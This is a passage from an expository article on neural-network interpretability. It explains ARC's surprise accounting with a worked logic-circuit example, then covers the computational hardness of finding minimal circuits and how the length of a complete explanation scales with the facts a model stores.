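The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, considers proof too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes heuristic explanations instead. These assume that parts of a network interact at random unless someone has pointed out a pattern, so their conclusions may change if someone finds a new one. We reason in the same way when we estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although nobody has proved it. For the model that outputs the largest of four numbers, a heuristic explanation gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

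ARC measures the quality of such an explanation in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is the number of free choices in it. The surprise of the behaviour is how unlikely the behaviour would still be by chance if we accept the explanation. They correspond to the length of a proof and the strength of its guarantee, but they have the same unit, so we can add them, and a lower total means a better explanation.

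ARC illustrates this with a circuit of logic gates. Eight inputs, each true or false, pass through seven AND and OR gates in the top half of the circuit. The same inputs pass through seven gates in the bottom half, and a final gate combines the two results. Some of the connections have NOT gates. The arrangement looks random, but the output is true for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits still surprising | Total |
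|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half also corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs carries one bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits. An OR gate is true for three of its four possible input pairs, so noticing that the final gate is an OR reduces the total to 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits.

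The third row compares each connection in the top half with its counterpart in the bottom half. At the eight inputs, exactly one of the two connections has a NOT gate. At the other seven pairs, both have one or neither does. Recording this takes 15 bits and implies a slight negative correlation of −0.125 between the two halves. This raises the probability of a true output to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.78125, and the total hardly changes.

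The last seven bits complete the explanation. If every AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other, the two halves always give opposite results, so one of them is true, which makes the output true. The pattern of NOT gates seemed almost worthless until this observation was added, so a partial explanation with a poor score may still lead to a good one.

The circuit has the same 15 AND and OR gates in every row, but the total surprise falls from 256 bits to 23. Probably no shorter explanation exists, because the bottom half of the pattern was made by copying and negating a random top half, and any further structure would be accidental. For a trained network, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If the two are equal, there is no reason to expect a shorter explanation.

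Under surprise accounting, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of memorised facts unless another explanation has a lower total surprise. A long explanation can therefore still be complete.

### Explanations compared with the network

ARC's post *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* considers the hope that an explanation never needs more parameters than the network it explains. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, so under that limit, explaining why it associates "happy" with "smile" could take up to 175 billion. No person could read an explanation that long, but a program might be able to learn it while the network is training.

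ARC concludes that this hope is not quite plausible, because simple rules can have complicated consequences. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off according to rules that take perhaps 200 bits to state. Some regularity in how the grid develops might be due to a particular pattern of 250 cells, and describing that pattern could take more bits than the rules that produce it.

ARC therefore proposes a weaker conjecture, that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. In the Game of Life, a pattern can only cause a noticeable regularity if it appears often, so a search that runs as long as the simulation should find it. ARC had neither a strong argument for the conjecture nor a clear counterexample. The more recent hope is for one explanation, roughly the size of the network, that would help answer typical questions about it.

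Many interpretability researchers hope for an explanation short enough for a person to understand, which ARC considers a significantly higher bar. Researchers disagree about whether such explanations generally exist. The steps of the IOI algorithm fit in a paragraph, but that paragraph does not account for everything the 26 heads do. Even for finding the largest of four numbers, a far simpler task than predicting text, the compact proofs left thousands of numbers unexplained. This could be a limit of the explanations that Gross and colleagues found, since shorter ones may exist.

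### The difficulty of finding the smallest circuit

Complexity theory gives firmer results for the narrower problem of finding the smallest circuit. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) defined the smallest circuit for networks of simple threshold units. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analysed many versions of the problem for MLPs, with neurons as nodes. In the basic version, the task is to find a set of neurons that gives the model's output when all other neurons are set to zero.

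| Problem | On one known input | On all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a circuit of at most a given size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Approximate the smallest circuit | no efficient method of the kinds studied | no efficient method of the kinds studied |
| Find a circuit with at least one essential neuron | efficient | unknown |

Solutions to an NP-complete problem are easy to check, but no known method finds them in every case without the running time growing extremely fast as the problem gets larger, and most researchers believe none exists. Trying every subset is infeasible, since even one MLP block in GPT-2 Small has 2³⁰⁷² subsets of neurons. The version for all inputs is thought to be harder still, because even checking a circuit requires ruling out counterexamples among all possible inputs. Restricting the problem to shallow networks does not make it easy.

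Adolfi and colleagues also show that, unless standard assumptions in complexity theory are wrong, no efficient method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum size, or within an arbitrarily small percentage of it. This result alone does not rule out a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most ten times the minimum size.

An efficient method exists for finding a quasi-minimal circuit, in which removing at least one known neuron breaks the behaviour, though the other neurons may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC is suited to problems of this kind, which helps explain why it can return circuits that are larger than necessary.

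A toy example from Hadad and colleagues shows how much the definition of "minimal" matters. A network has two inputs, a and b, and six nodes. Its output is the XOR of all the nodes, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The nodes compute

b, a, a, a XOR b, a XOR b, 0

The repeated values cancel, so the output is always b.

| Standard | Example of a circuit that meets it | Size |
|---|---|---|
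| Removing at least one particular node breaks it | the first five nodes | 5 |
| Removing any single node breaks it | b, a, a | 3 |
| Removing any set of nodes breaks it | a, a XOR b | 2 |
| No correct circuit has fewer nodes | b | 1 |

All four circuits give the right output for every input. The three-node circuit passes a test that removes one node at a time, but removing both copies of *a* leaves a correct one-node circuit. The two-node circuit has no unnecessary parts but is still twice the minimum size.

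These hardness results describe the worst case, and trained networks could have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far suggests that they don't. They also note that the version of the problem for a known input can be translated into a standard logic problem, for which good solvers exist. Their theorems concern MLPs, so they are most relevant to searches for circuits of neurons in transformers.

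Finding a small circuit proves that the minimum size is no larger, but proving that no smaller circuit exists requires a lower bound. Hadad and colleagues calculated a lower bound by looking for small groups of components whose removal breaks the full model. Suppose that removing components A and B together breaks the model, and so does removing B and C together or D alone. Every faithful circuit must then contain at least one component from each group. The smallest set that does so is B and D, so no faithful circuit can have fewer than two components.

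This reasoning holds only if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. Ordinary faithfulness scores lack this property, but Hadad and colleagues showed that a sufficiently strict guarantee can provide it. In some of their image classifiers, a circuit found by removing components one at a time matched the lower bound on size, so it was the smallest possible. The method depends on software for verifying neural networks, which cannot yet handle the largest models.

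Reported circuit sizes for language models are usually upper bounds on the true minimum, and nobody knows how large the gap is or whether it changes with scale.

### Capability and the total amount of information

There is a simple argument that a more capable model must have a longer complete explanation. Suppose a model knows N unrelated facts, and each has m equally likely answers. Storing them takes at least

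N × log₂ m bits

A model that stores a million facts, with 1,000 possible answers to each, needs about 10 million bits to store them. An explanation that accounts for every answer has to include the same information, because no rule predicts one fact from the others. If another model stores ten times as many facts, this part of its explanation has to be ten times as long.

The argument applies only to knowledge without a pattern. A model can also become more capable by replacing many separate cases with a rule. A table of all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 takes about 76,000 bits, at log₂ 199 ≈ 7.6 bits per answer. Memorising half of the table would take about 38,000 bits and give the right answer half the time. Column addition gives every answer using only the 55 sums of two single digits, which take about 230 bits, and a rule for carrying. It is therefore more accurate than the half-table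 and has a much shorter description. The language models studied so far use something between a table and a rule.

A general-purpose model must store unrelated facts as well as rules. A full explanation of it should therefore get longer as it stores more facts, unless better rules shorten the explanation by more than the added facts lengthen it.

Even if the complete explanation of a large model is enormous, the explanation of almost any single answer could be short. To explain one remembered fact, we need to describe the lookup mechanism that all the facts share, state the answer, and identify which of the N facts the model used. Identifying the fact takes log₂ N bits. As a model goes from a million facts to a billion, this rises only from about 20 bits to 30, while the total information stored grows a thousandfold.

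This reply assumes that the other facts do not interfere. In a network with superposition, many facts share the same neurons, so a full account of one answer has to explain why the others did not disturb it. A proof would have to bound all of that interference, so it could grow with every fact the model learns. A heuristic explanation can stay short by treating the interference as random noise until someone finds a pattern in it. Whether single behaviours stay simple as models improve therefore depends partly on how rigorous an explanation has to be.
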